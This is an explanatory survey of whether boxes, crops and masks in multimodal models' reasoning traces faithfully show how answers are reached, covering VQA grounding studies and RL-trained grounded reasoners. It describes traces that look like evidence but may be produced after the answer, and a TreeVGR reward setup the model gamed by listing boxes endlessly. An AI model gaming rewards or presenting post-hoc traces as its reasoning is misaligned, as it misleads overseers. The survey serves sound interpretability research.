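# Do bounding boxes and segmentation masks show how multimodal models reason?

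## What a grounded reasoning trace is, and what would make it an explanation

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read charts, find small details in photographs, question long documents and describe medical scans. Many of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. Some also mark parts of the image as they reason, by writing the coordinates of a rectangle, requesting an enlarged view of one corner, or outlining an object pixel by pixel. A grounded trace is a reasoning record that includes image regions alongside text.

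A grounded trace alone cannot show whether the model used the region it marked to reach its answer. When a model draws a box around a road sign and then gives the speed limit, a reader will naturally take the trace as an explanation and assume that the limit came from the sign. It may have, but a model that had its answer before it drew anything could produce the same box and the same words. Telling these cases apart takes experiments, and which experiments make sense depends on how the image and the box get into the model.

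### From pixels to an answer

Most current vision-language models share a three-part design, described in the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025). A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what is there. A connector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The language model receives the image tokens and text tokens (words or pieces of words) as one sequence. It predicts the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

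*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes each new token as a draw from P(next token | text so far, v, Q), where v is the image features and Q is the question. In this ordinary arrangement, the encoder runs once and v never changes. The model can use all of v at every step, so after writing the coordinates of a box it can still draw on the rest of the image. The coordinates also become part of the text so far, so a box can influence the answer without providing a new view of the image.

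### Boxes, points, crops and masks

Four numbers define a bounding box: the horizontal and vertical positions of its top-left corner, then those of its bottom-right corner. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measure both positions from the top left of the image on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the image's size. In one example, the model marks a blue mug with [131, 138, 440, 502]. A point has two numbers and should fall on the object. A mask is the set of pixels that marks an object's exact shape. A crop is a rectangular piece of the image, usually enlarged, that goes back to the model as a new image.

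Masks hold the most information, and boxes and points can be computed from them. Zhang and colleagues compute their training boxes from masks. They place each training point at the interior pixel farthest from the mask's edge, so it lands on the object even when the object is crescent-shaped.

Boxes are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an annotator draws [100, 100, 300, 300] around an object and a model draws [200, 100, 400, 300]. Each box covers 200 × 200 = 40,000 units. They share a strip of 100 × 200 = 20,000 units and together cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 20,000 = 60,000, so the IoU is about 0.33. If the model had drawn [100, 100, 500, 300], its box would contain the whole object plus an equal area beside it, and the IoU would be 0.5. A low IoU can therefore mean that the box is in the wrong place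 or that it contains the whole object along with some of its surroundings. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *VGR*, enlarged the boxes in their training data so that the model would keep some of the surroundings.

### How a region enters the computation

The same rectangle on a user's screen can come from quite different machinery.

In the simplest design, the model writes coordinates as text and continues reasoning. Fan, He and colleagues (2025) train models this way in *GRIT* and state that the model receives no further pixels after it writes a box. The box can therefore affect the answer only through the few number tokens it adds to the context. Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, explain that this design is attractive because the system does not have to process any crops and the model needs no special modules.

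Crop-and-zoom systems do process new pixels. The model issues a tool call with coordinates, a program cuts out and enlarges that region, and the encoder turns it into new image tokens. A number plate that occupied part of one patch in the original may now span dozens, so the crop can supply detail that the first encoding lost. A crop can also mislead. Su and colleagues describe a model that, when identifying a product's material, zooms in on the wooden table underneath by mistake and then produces a coherent analysis of wood grain.

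VGR replays stored image features without running the encoder again. The model writes a box between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the system fetches the features for that region from a stored map of the image and inserts them into the context. The replayed tokens carry finer detail than the model had at the start, because the system averages features over 4 × 4 blocks for the initial high-resolution view and over 2 × 2 blocks for the replay.

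Masks usually come from a component separate from the language model. The survey *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (2025) credits a system named LISA with the first design of this kind, and *Reasoning to Attend* (2024) describes how it works. The language model emits a special segmentation token. The system passes the hidden state at that token (the vector of internal activations in the last layer) through a small network, then feeds the result and visual features of the image to a decoder, which draws the mask. The language model never receives the mask as input in this design, so the mask cannot have shaped the text, although the hidden state used to produce it may have much in common with whatever shaped the text.

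A model can also give a region as a citation. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about long PDF documents and requires them to draw boxes around the passages that support each answer. If a model writes a citation after its answer, the citation cannot have influenced that answer, but it can still point to the right passage.

### The case for showing regions

Proponents argue that plain-text reasoning is hard to check against an image. A reader cannot tell from a sentence such as "the red car is near the entrance" which pixels the claim is about, and a model can write a fluent description of an image it has barely used. Zhang and colleagues write, "Visual thinking should not only sound right; it should show its evidence." They want reasoning that people can check and developers can supervise. Their training method therefore rewards the model for correct answers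 and, with half the weight, for boxes or points that match the objects in question, which are easier to score than a vague phrase.

Fan and colleagues go further, saying that the boxes mark regions "that the model consults during its reasoning process" and that this makes the reasoning more transparent and verifiable. "Consults" implies that the regions influence the reasoning, but the training does not enforce this. GRIT's format reward gives half a point if the trace contains at least one well-formed box, wherever that box lies. An optional reward for counting questions checks the number of boxes but not their position. Fan and colleagues do report a high correlation between the boxed regions and the text around them, but a correlation within the trace does not show how the model reached its answer.

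Su and colleagues describe intermediate images as "a form of manipulable and verifiable thought". Their best example is a geometry problem in which the model draws an auxiliary line and then looks at the new diagram. The line makes visible what would otherwise be hard to deduce, and they call the resulting chain of reasoning highly interpretable.

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), the announcement of the o3 and o4-mini models (both since deprecated), makes a narrower claim. It describes models that crop, zoom and rotate images inside their chain-of-thought, and promises more thorough, accurate and reliable analysis. Its evidence is benchmark scores, including 95.7% on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution images. The announcement never presents the crops as an account of why the model answered as it did. Its list of limitations includes redundant tool calls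 and image manipulations, which are steps in the trace that the answer did not need.

These are good reasons to want grounded traces, but they are of different kinds, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, for example, see grounding as an "interpretable link" between words and image, but they note that later studies found no causal relationship between training models to localise objects and a reduction in hallucinated objects.

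### Accurate, plausible, faithful, checkable

Localisation accuracy, measured by IoU, is how well a stated region matches the region that people annotated as relevant. A high score therefore means that the model pointed where a person would have pointed.

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. The judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

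Jacovi and Goldberg rule out both human judgement and human annotations as tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Annotations record what the model should have done rather than what it did. By this standard, even a high IoU score is not evidence that a box is faithful. A faithful box could also score zero. If a model names an umbrella's colour from its reflection in a puddle and boxes the puddle, the box shows what the model used but does not overlap the annotator's box around the umbrella. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a model is inherently interpretable. If a model has to write boxes before it answers, its transparency is still a hypothesis that needs the same tests as any other explanation.

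Checkability is whether a person can use the region to verify the answer. Ma and colleagues want this property from citations in legal, financial and medical documents, and it does not require faithfulness. If a model cites the right table cell, an auditor can read the cell and confirm the figure, however the model arrived at it. The auditor does not learn whether the model would have noticed a different figure in that cell, which is often what matters when deciding how far to trust the system on the next thousand documents.

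### A red umbrella

A user gives a model a photograph of a street in the rain and asks what colour the umbrella is. The model writes "red umbrella", draws a box around the umbrella, and answers "red". The answer is correct, and the box is accurate, plausible and easy to check. At least five different causal processes could have produced this output.

| How the model arrived at "red" | Intervention | Result that would support the story |
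|---|---|---|
| It drew the box and then took the colour from the boxed region | Move the box to a blue car at the moment the model writes it | The answer changes to "blue" |
| It had settled on "red" from the umbrella's pixels before it drew the box | Stop the trace before the box and force an answer; separately, recolour the umbrella | "Red" already leads before the box, and the early answer follows the new colour |
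| The word "red" in the label carried the colour forward | Change the label to "blue umbrella" and leave the coordinates alone | The answer changes to "blue" |
| It used something else in the image, such as a shop sign advertising red umbrellas | Cover the sign; separately, recolour the umbrella | The answer changes without the sign and ignores the umbrella's new colour |
| It guessed, because red umbrellas are common in photographs | Withhold the image | The answer is still "red" |

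The format that Zhang and colleagues use puts a descriptive label, such as "blue mug", before the box's coordinates. When the question is about colour, the model may already have written the answer before it gives any coordinates.

For a question this simple, the model is also quite likely to reach its answer before it draws the box. According to *From Perception to Integration* (2026), vision-language models can make the component visual judgements of a problem without explicit reasoning, but have more trouble combining them. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) detect early answers by cutting the written reasoning off after each step, prompting the model for its answer at once, and recording the probability of each option. Across 18 models, the eventual answer often led before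 the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Early answers can also be wrong. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8% of its errors. These experiments show that the pattern is common, but both used ordinary written reasoning, so a system that draws boxes needs its own test.

In the umbrella example, an early answer would show that drawing the box was not a step toward the answer. The model still used the umbrella's pixels, and the box correctly marks where the evidence was. People who ask whether a box is "faithful" may mean either that it marks the evidence the model used or that drawing it helped produce the answer, and the two claims need different experiments.

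### Interventions on the image and on the trace

An intervention changes one thing and measures what happens to the answer. Changing part of the image tests whether the model used those pixels. A region is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if the model can reach the answer from it alone. Jacovi and Goldberg describe graded versions of both tests, which measure how far the prediction moves. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.97. Greying out the umbrella lowers this to 0.35, while greying out everything else lowers it only to 0.95. The umbrella is then close to necessary, with a drop of 0.62, and close to sufficient, with a drop of 0.02.

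Such numbers need careful interpretation. A grey rectangle in the middle of a street is unusual and may itself disturb the model, so the experimenter should also grey out other regions of the same size. Redundant evidence can also hide what the model relies on. If the photograph contains both the umbrella and the sign, the answer may survive the loss of either one, and only erasing both will show that the model used them. This violates the assumption, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that the parts of an input contribute independently. The results also depend on which model is tested. To build their benchmark, Ma and colleagues masked pieces of evidence one at a time and kept those without which a strong model could no longer answer. This shows that the question requires the evidence, but not that a different model used it, even if that model answered correctly and cited the passage.

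Neither image test can show that the model used the box to reach its answer, because a model that saw the umbrella, settled on "red" and drew the box afterwards would pass both. To test that, the experimenter has to change the trace. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot control, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from traces alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the steps of the trace causally mediate the output. Only an intervention can establish mechanistic faithfulness. *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026) infers a "causal link" from steps to answer because, in its experiments, a correct answer followed a correct reasoning path in 76.08% of cases and rarely followed a flawed one. Easy images would produce the same pattern even if the answer did not depend on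 the steps, since a model that sees the scene clearly will tend to get both right.

Yan and colleagues point out that scrambling the coordinates in a finished trace and asking for the answer again is not enough to test whether the answer depends on them. If the model has already written that object A is to the left of object B, that sentence still carries the information from the original coordinates. They therefore randomise each coordinate as the model generates it and discard the stored computation, so that everything the model writes afterwards is based on the false location. In the open models they tested, accuracy mostly held up, except on counting.

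A null result of this kind may mean that the model ignores its boxes, or that it is already so confident that more evidence can barely change its confidence, which is known as saturation. If the model already gives "red" a probability of 0.97, even a perfectly informative crop can add only 0.03. Questions that the model cannot answer before it sees the crop are a better test.

A model's answers can also depend on a visual step that doesn't improve them. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models under four matched conditions: text reasoning only, visual actions that the model plans but nobody carries out, actions carried out correctly, and actions that return a corrupted picture. On questions about the attributes of objects in 3D scenes, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 91% with correct pictures and 75% with corrupted ones, so its answers depended on the pictures it received. But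 it scored 94% with text reasoning alone, so even the correct pictures did not improve its accuracy. A gain in accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a visual step to be part of how the model reached its answer.

Few explanations will pass every test on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will differ from it somewhere. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. For example, a model might identify the colour of one umbrella without relying on the box it draws, but need its points to keep track when counting forty umbrellas.

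## Earlier visual question answering: training models to look where people look

Before models wrote box coordinates into their reasoning, researchers asked whether neural networks use the parts of an image that a person would use. They worked on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer, usually from a fixed list of a few thousand. Most of these models showed the user no regions, so researchers used the network's internal workings to determine which regions mattered and compared them with regions that people had marked. Later they trained networks to make the two sets of regions agree.

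### Human attention maps, 2016 to 2018

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. A second group got 78.7% right from the partly sharpened images, against 80.0% with the full images, so the sharpened regions held nearly all the evidence people needed. The dataset, VQA-HAT, has attention maps for about 60,000 image-question pairs.

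Many VQA models of the time had an attention mechanism, which weights each part of the image and passes on the weighted average of the features. Das and colleagues ranked the cells of a 14 × 14 grid by weight and correlated each model's ranking with the ranking from the human maps. The best model's correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.62 between two people. A program that predicts where people glance when they have no question did better than any VQA model, at 0.50, largely because it favours the centre of the image, where the subjects of questions also tend to be. On human maps without this central bias, its correlation fell to −0.06 and the best VQA model's fell to 0.11.

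These correlations measure plausibility, and the human maps are an imperfect standard even for that. Das and colleagues note that if a map covering the cat is enough to name the animal, so is any larger map that includes the cat.

In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) built a model with two attention maps, one for choosing an answer and one for justifying it in a sentence. They distinguished introspective explanations from justifications, roughly the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. In their example of a skier, the answering map highlighted the skis and legs, and the justifying map highlighted other things that the sentence mentioned.

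*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), the later version of this work, presents the second map as the explanation. The model first predicts an answer, then uses it with the image and question to produce the second map and the sentence, so this map could not have influenced the answer. It still agreed better than the answering map with the evidence people had marked, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.22. On a second task, recognising activities, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01.

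These explanations still helped people guess whether the model had answered correctly. When people saw the correct answer but not the model's, the explanation raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%. But the model produces its explanation from its own answer, so the explanation may have helped just by revealing that answer. When the model wrongly answered "vacuuming", for example, it pointed to something like a vacuum cleaner and justified "vacuuming".

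### HINT and self-critical reasoning, 2019

By then researchers knew that VQA models often relied on how common each answer was. About 40% of questions beginning "what sport" had the answer "tennis", so a model could get many of them right without using the image. In 2018 researchers released VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), which re-splits an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A standard model called UpDn, which receives an image as a list of detected objects, scored about 63% on VQA v2 and 40% on VQA-CP. Researchers hoped to close this gap by training the model to rely on the right regions of the image.

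Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, did this in three steps:

1. They gave each detected object a human importance score, E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in is the average value of the human attention map inside the object's box and E_out the average outside it. An object with averages of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.86.
2. They computed the network's own importance score for each object from gradients, which measure how much the correct answer's score would change if the object's features changed slightly.
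3. They compared the two rankings. For every pair of objects that the network ranked in the wrong order, they added the difference between its two scores to the training loss. If people ranked the umbrella above a car but the network gave the umbrella 0.2 and the car 0.5, the penalty was 0.3.

Training also kept the ordinary loss for wrong answers. With human maps for only 6% of the data, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights produced no gain, with accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explained that later layers need not use the regions that attention selects. To check this, they masked objects one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The correlation with these changes was only 0.10 for attention weights, compared with 0.48 for gradient scores.

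HINT computes importance for the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model gives. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes a model that answered "hot dog" when asked what a man was eating, although he was eating a banana. The banana was the most influential object for the correct answer, "banana", but it also supported "hot dog", which was more common in training.

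Their method starts from a set of six objects that are probably relevant. One loss penalises the network if objects outside the set influence the correct answer more than the most influential object inside it. A second loss applies to up to five wrong answers that the network ranks above the correct one, and penalises the network if that same object supports them more than it supports the correct answer. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5%. Wrong predictions were more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was on 19.6% of test questions, down from 35.5%.

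In hindsight, two of Wu and Mooney's results look suspicious. Their method still reached 48.5% accuracy when they took the relevant objects from nouns in the question and answer instead of from human explanations, although the noun-based sets contained only a little over half of the objects in the explanation-based sets. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy fell slightly on counting questions, which require a model to find every object.

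### Training on the wrong regions, 2020

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the regions were responsible for these gains. They took a trained UpDn model and fine-tuned it with HINT or self-critical reasoning (SCR), using four sets of importance scores. The first set came from people. For the second, they subtracted each human score from 1, so that the model learned to rely on whatever people had ignored. The third set was random, and the fourth was randomized again on every pass through the data. They averaged each result over five runs.

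| Regions used in training | HINT, all questions | HINT, yes/no | SCR, all questions | SCR, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| Relevant, from people | 48.2% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 70.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 67.2% | 49.2% | 73.4% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 66.9% | 49.1% | 74.7% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 67.1% | 49.2% | 74.7% |

Shrestha and colleagues found that the wrong regions worked as well as the right ones, with no statistically significant difference between the versions of either method. Every version did differ significantly from UpDn alone. The versions also tended to succeed on the same questions. HINT with human regions and HINT with changing random regions were both right or both wrong on 91.9% of the test questions, compared with 83.6% for HINT and UpDn.

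Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set, and the order is reversed in the test set. UpDn learned to favour "no", and so did worse than chance on yes/no questions. Any extra loss that weakened this bias would raise test accuracy. Training accuracy fits this account, falling from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT, even with human regions. On VQA v2, whose answer statistics do not shift between training and test, HINT lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

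They then tried a loss that didn't use image regions and pushed the model to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero. When they applied this loss to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% on VQA-CP.

Training on human regions did affect the network somewhat. Its importance scores correlated with human maps at 0.10 when HINT used human regions, at 0.05 to 0.06 when HINT used random regions, and at 0.01 without HINT. But the higher correlation had no visible effect on accuracy. Even with human regions, the most influential object was among the three most relevant for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

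The benchmark was also part of the problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other, and that most researchers had used the test set to choose between versions of their models. Methods could therefore score well by reversing the answer frequencies in the training set. On some types of question, even a program that drew answers at random beat the best published models.

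An accuracy gain from region supervision is therefore evidence that a model uses the regions only if training on wrong regions does not produce the same gain. This control also applies to newer systems, and in 2026 researchers ran a version of it by training models on randomised coordinates.

### A method that passes the control, 2022

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) responded directly to the negative result. Like HINT, it rewards agreement between the model's importance scores and human ones. It also trains the model to answer correctly from the marked objects alone, to be uncertain when it receives only the unmarked ones, and to give the unmarked ones no importance. These added objectives train how the model uses the evidence, so it cannot satisfy them just by ranking objects as people do.

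VisFIS improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on test data whose answer distribution differed from the training data. Random regions did not produce this improvement, so region supervision can help because of what the regions contain. Ying and colleagues found that agreement between a model's importance scores and human ones was associated with correct answers only when the model's scores accurately reflected what it relied on. Their measures of right reasoning, such as accuracy on the marked objects alone, predicted performance on the shifted data no better than ordinary accuracy did.

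### Removing the regions and checking the answer, 2023

A more direct test is to remove image regions and check whether the answer changes. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) turned this into a metric called FPVG in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. The model answers each question with all detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. It passes a question if its original answer stays the same with only the relevant objects (sufficiency) and changes with only the irrelevant ones (necessity). The original answer does not have to be correct.

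Reich and colleagues tested models on GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions with records of which objects matter.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions that pass FPVG |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 55.5% | 25.4% |
| UpDn with HINT | 55.6% | 26.0% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.5% | 26.4% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 57.1% | 32.6% |
| VLR | 57.3% | 36.2% |

OSCAR+, a large pretrained model, was by far the most accurate but passed the test barely more often than UpDn. VLR, which follows explicit rules to look up answers among the detected objects, passed most often. HINT barely changed UpDn's result, while VisFIS improved it by seven points. Nearly three quarters of UpDn's correct answers failed the test.

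Some of those failures probably shouldn't count against the model, since its answer can stay the same even after evidence it used is removed. Reich and colleagues point out that incomplete annotations can cause this. For a question about the colour of a football shirt, the annotations may list one player as relevant and leave team-mates in the same shirt among the "irrelevant" objects. The pass rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model uses the right evidence.

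On a version of GQA with shifted answer statistics, UpDn gave 0.77 correct answers for every wrong one on questions where it passed FPVG, and 0.43 where it failed. Without the shift, the ratios were 1.35 and 1.11. Using the relevant objects seems to matter more when guessing from answer statistics no longer works, although some of the difference could come from easier questions.

### Missing evidence and weak tests, 2024

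Another objection to the earlier experiments is that the models often didn't receive the evidence they needed. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that only 30% of their GQA training questions had everything needed to answer them among the detected objects. For the others, the detector had missed or mislabelled something necessary. Training a model to rely on the correct location helps little if the input describes a cow there as something else. If the same was true of the data used in 2020, human regions may have been little more useful than random ones.

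Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs and tested on questions with complete evidence and shifted statistics. With these changes, VisFIS raised UpDn's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with a rise from 55.9% to 57.6% under the usual training. Aligning attention weights, which had failed in 2019, raised it to 66.2%. The gains were smaller when they chose the relevant objects by location without checking their content, so the quality of the regions mattered here. But they found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose questions people wrote freely. Their reply to the negative result is therefore convincing for GQA's questions about named objects, but much weaker for the freely written questions on which HINT became known.

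*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), a second paper by the same pair, applied FPVG to VQA-CP. UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly while failing FPVG and only 14% correctly while passing it, so most of its correct answers lacked good grounding, even on a benchmark designed to penalize shortcuts. The paper proposes a stricter test that keeps the question and changes the object. If the answer was "cat", the altered input describes a dog in the same place, and the model has to answer "dog". UpDn's accuracy fell from 40% with the original inputs to 16% with the altered ones. After training on corrected inputs, it reached 64% with the altered ones. The models in this experiment received word-based descriptions of objects instead of visual features, which made exact edits easy, but it is unclear how well the result applies to photographs.

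## Coordinates written into the reasoning text

Unlike most of the networks in those earlier experiments, newer models write box or point coordinates between their sentences. Because these boxes are only text, experimenters can test their influence directly by changing the numbers while keeping the image and question the same.

### Rewards for writing boxes

Many vision-language models can locate an object on request and reason in text, but have trouble doing both at once. When Fan and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to reason with bounding boxes before answering, its accuracy on questions about spatial relations fell from 49.5% to 37.5%. After GRIT training, its accuracy reached 72.9%.

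GRIT and two later systems, TreeVGR and iVGR, use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several traces for the same question, and a program scores each one. Training makes traces that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If four traces score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect. What the model learns about boxes therefore depends on which features of a trace the program scores.

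GRIT's score rewards correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o, but not well-placed boxes, so a correct answer scores the same whether the trace boxes the right object or empty sky. Training therefore needs no annotated boxes, and Fan and colleagues used just 20 questions with answers. The boxes still became more accurate, with mean IoU on counting questions rising from 0.11 under prompting alone to 0.45. Some of this rise may come from the model learning to produce boxes reliably, rather than to place them better.

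Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, objected that scoring only the answer makes it hard to tell what the boxes contribute. Their model, TreeVGR, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns in two stages. It first imitates 35,000 written traces that contain boxes. In about 4,700 of these, Wang and colleagues planted a random wrong box, followed by the sentence "Wait, this box seems to be wrong". The second stage is reinforcement learning on 37,000 questions with annotated boxes. A trace gets one point for the right answer, one for the format, and up to one for its boxes:

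box reward = ½ (recall + precision)

Recall is the average IoU between each annotated box and the model's best match for it. Precision is the average IoU between each of the model's boxes and its best match among the annotated boxes. Suppose an image has two annotated boxes and the model draws one of them perfectly and nothing else. Recall is 0.5, precision is 1, and the reward is 0.75. If the model draws both perfectly but adds eight boxes on empty background, recall is 1, precision is 0.2, and the reward falls to 0.6.

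Wang and colleagues tested each part of the reward on TreeBench, their set of 405 questions about small objects in crowded photographs.

| Rewards in the second stage | Accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 39.0% | 0.23 |
| Answer and format | 38.0% | 0.27 |
| Answer, format and recall | 0.0% | 0.78 |
| Answer, format and precision | 45.4% | 0.21 |
| Answer, format, recall and precision | 50.4% | 0.44 |

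When the box reward measured recall but not precision, the model listed boxes endlessly and never answered, so its accuracy was zero even though its localisation score was by far the highest. Rewarding precision without recall raised accuracy by 7.4 points over the version with no box reward, but mean IoU fell. The full reward gave the highest accuracy, which is consistent with good boxes leading to good answers, but the comparison doesn't include a version that rewards wrong boxes. In 2020, that control overturned the same inference about HINT.

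Wang and colleagues also found that TreeVGR's boxes tended to have lower IoU when its answers were wrong. The link was clear for questions about what an object looks like and weaker for questions that require reasoning about several objects. This link could appear even if the answers don't depend on the boxes, because easily visible objects may be easier both to locate and to answer questions about.

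### Boxes that match the text

GRIT's training does not constrain where the boxes go, so Fan and colleagues tested whether they matched the surrounding text. They drew the boxes from a trace on one copy of the image and the same number of random boxes on another. They then gave GPT-4o both copies and the reasoning text, with the coordinates hidden, and asked it to pick the copy that matched the text. GRIT's traces did better on this test than traces from models that Fan and colleagues had only prompted or fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but worse than 20 traces written by people.

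This test measures whether a sentence about a zebra comes with a box around a zebra. A model that chose its answer and added matching boxes afterwards would pass. Random boxes are also easy to beat, because most of them contain nothing the text mentions.

An example in GRIT shows how loosely boxes and answer can be connected. The question is how many zebras are in a picture, and the correct answer is seven. The trace starts with a count of six and then lists seven boxes. The next passage, where the model is supposed to reconsider, describes the coordinates as accurate and complete but never compares the number of boxes with the initial count. The boxes fit the text well enough, since they are about zebras, but the count came before them.

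Fan and colleagues also changed the traces, which is closer to a causal test. GRIT's traces have a first pass, which usually contains the boxes, followed by a rethinking passage. For 100 questions, they deleted the boxes from the first pass and had the model rewrite the rethinking passage. The model's attention to the image during the first 50 tokens of that passage was higher when the boxes were present.

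So the boxes change something inside the model. But Fan and colleagues averaged attention over all the image tokens, so the extra attention may not have gone to the boxed regions. They also did not report whether the answers changed. In the 2019 experiments with HINT, attention weights revealed little about which objects a network's answer depended on. A rise in average attention is even weaker evidence of what an answer depends on.

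Wang and colleagues present attention maps for TreeVGR and conclude that the written boxes guide the model's focus. But the maps show where the model attends while it writes the box. A model has to find an object before it can write the object's coordinates, so it would attend there even if it never used the box again. In one of their failure cases, the box is accurate and the answer is still wrong.

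### Keeping the training and dropping the boxes

In *iVGR*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need their boxes by prompting TreeVGR and DeepEyes, a crop-and-zoom system, to reason in plain text instead. They changed only the prompt. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by one percentage point for both models, from 74.7% to 75.7% for TreeVGR and from 74.1% to 75.1% for DeepEyes. Each model did better without boxes on six of the eight benchmarks, even though it had been trained to use them.

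Zhang, Zhong and colleagues concluded that a model can learn to locate objects by writing boxes and keep the ability when it stops writing them. They built iVGR to encourage this. During training, the model answers each question in two ways, with boxes and in plain text. The traces with boxes earn the same rewards as TreeVGR's. The plain-text traces earn points for format and accuracy, plus up to one point for consistency. A second language model scores consistency by comparing the plain-text trace with the best boxed trace so far for the same question. Only boxed traces with a correct answer and a box reward above 0.3 qualify. The plain-text trace gets 1 if it describes the same image content, 0.7 if it either omits or adds details, 0.3 if it does both, and 0 if it contradicts the boxed trace.

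The resulting model averages 72.4% accuracy over five benchmarks when it answers in plain text and 71.5% when it writes boxes. The researchers also trained one model only on plain-text traces and another only on boxed traces, then had both answer in plain text, without boxes. The model trained on plain text scored 69.1%, and the one trained with boxes scored 71.1%. So when a paper reports that training with boxes improved a model's accuracy, the boxes in the traces that users read may have contributed nothing to the gain.

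Box quality mattered somewhat. The consistency reward raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 72.4% when the boxed traces had an IoU of at least 0.3, and still raised it to 71.5% when the reference boxes had an IoU below 0.1, meaning nearly all of them were in the wrong place. Differences this small may be partly noise, but they suggest that some of the benefit came from the descriptions rather than the locations.

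iVGR also complicates GRIT's attention result. At the model's last layer, attention to the image was highest for iVGR reasoning in plain text, above a model that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had trained only to write boxes. A model can evidently attend more to an image without writing any coordinates.

### Randomising each coordinate as the model writes it

Removing the boxes through the prompt changes the whole style of the trace. Yan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a model writes its usual trace but with wrong coordinates.

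Editing the coordinates in a finished trace is too weak a test of whether the model uses them, because later sentences may already contain the information they contributed. In one example, the model is asked where a knife lies relative to a cake. It places the cake at [516, 472] and the knife at [81, 480], writes that the knife is to the left, and answers "left of". If an experimenter then changes the knife's coordinates to [900, 480], the model can still repeat the sentence that says the knife is to the left.

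Yan and colleagues therefore intervene while the model is still writing:

1. The model writes a coordinate, such as [516, 472] for the cake.
2. A program replaces it with a random one.
3. The program clears the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, and recomputes it from the edited text. Otherwise traces of the original numbers could survive there.
4. The model continues from the false coordinate, and the program repeats the procedure at the next one.

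Any later sentence that compares positions by their coordinates can now use only false numbers. The words are unchanged, so the trace still mentions a cake and a knife. The method adapts a test from research on written reasoning, in which experimenters insert a mistake into a trace and let the model continue.

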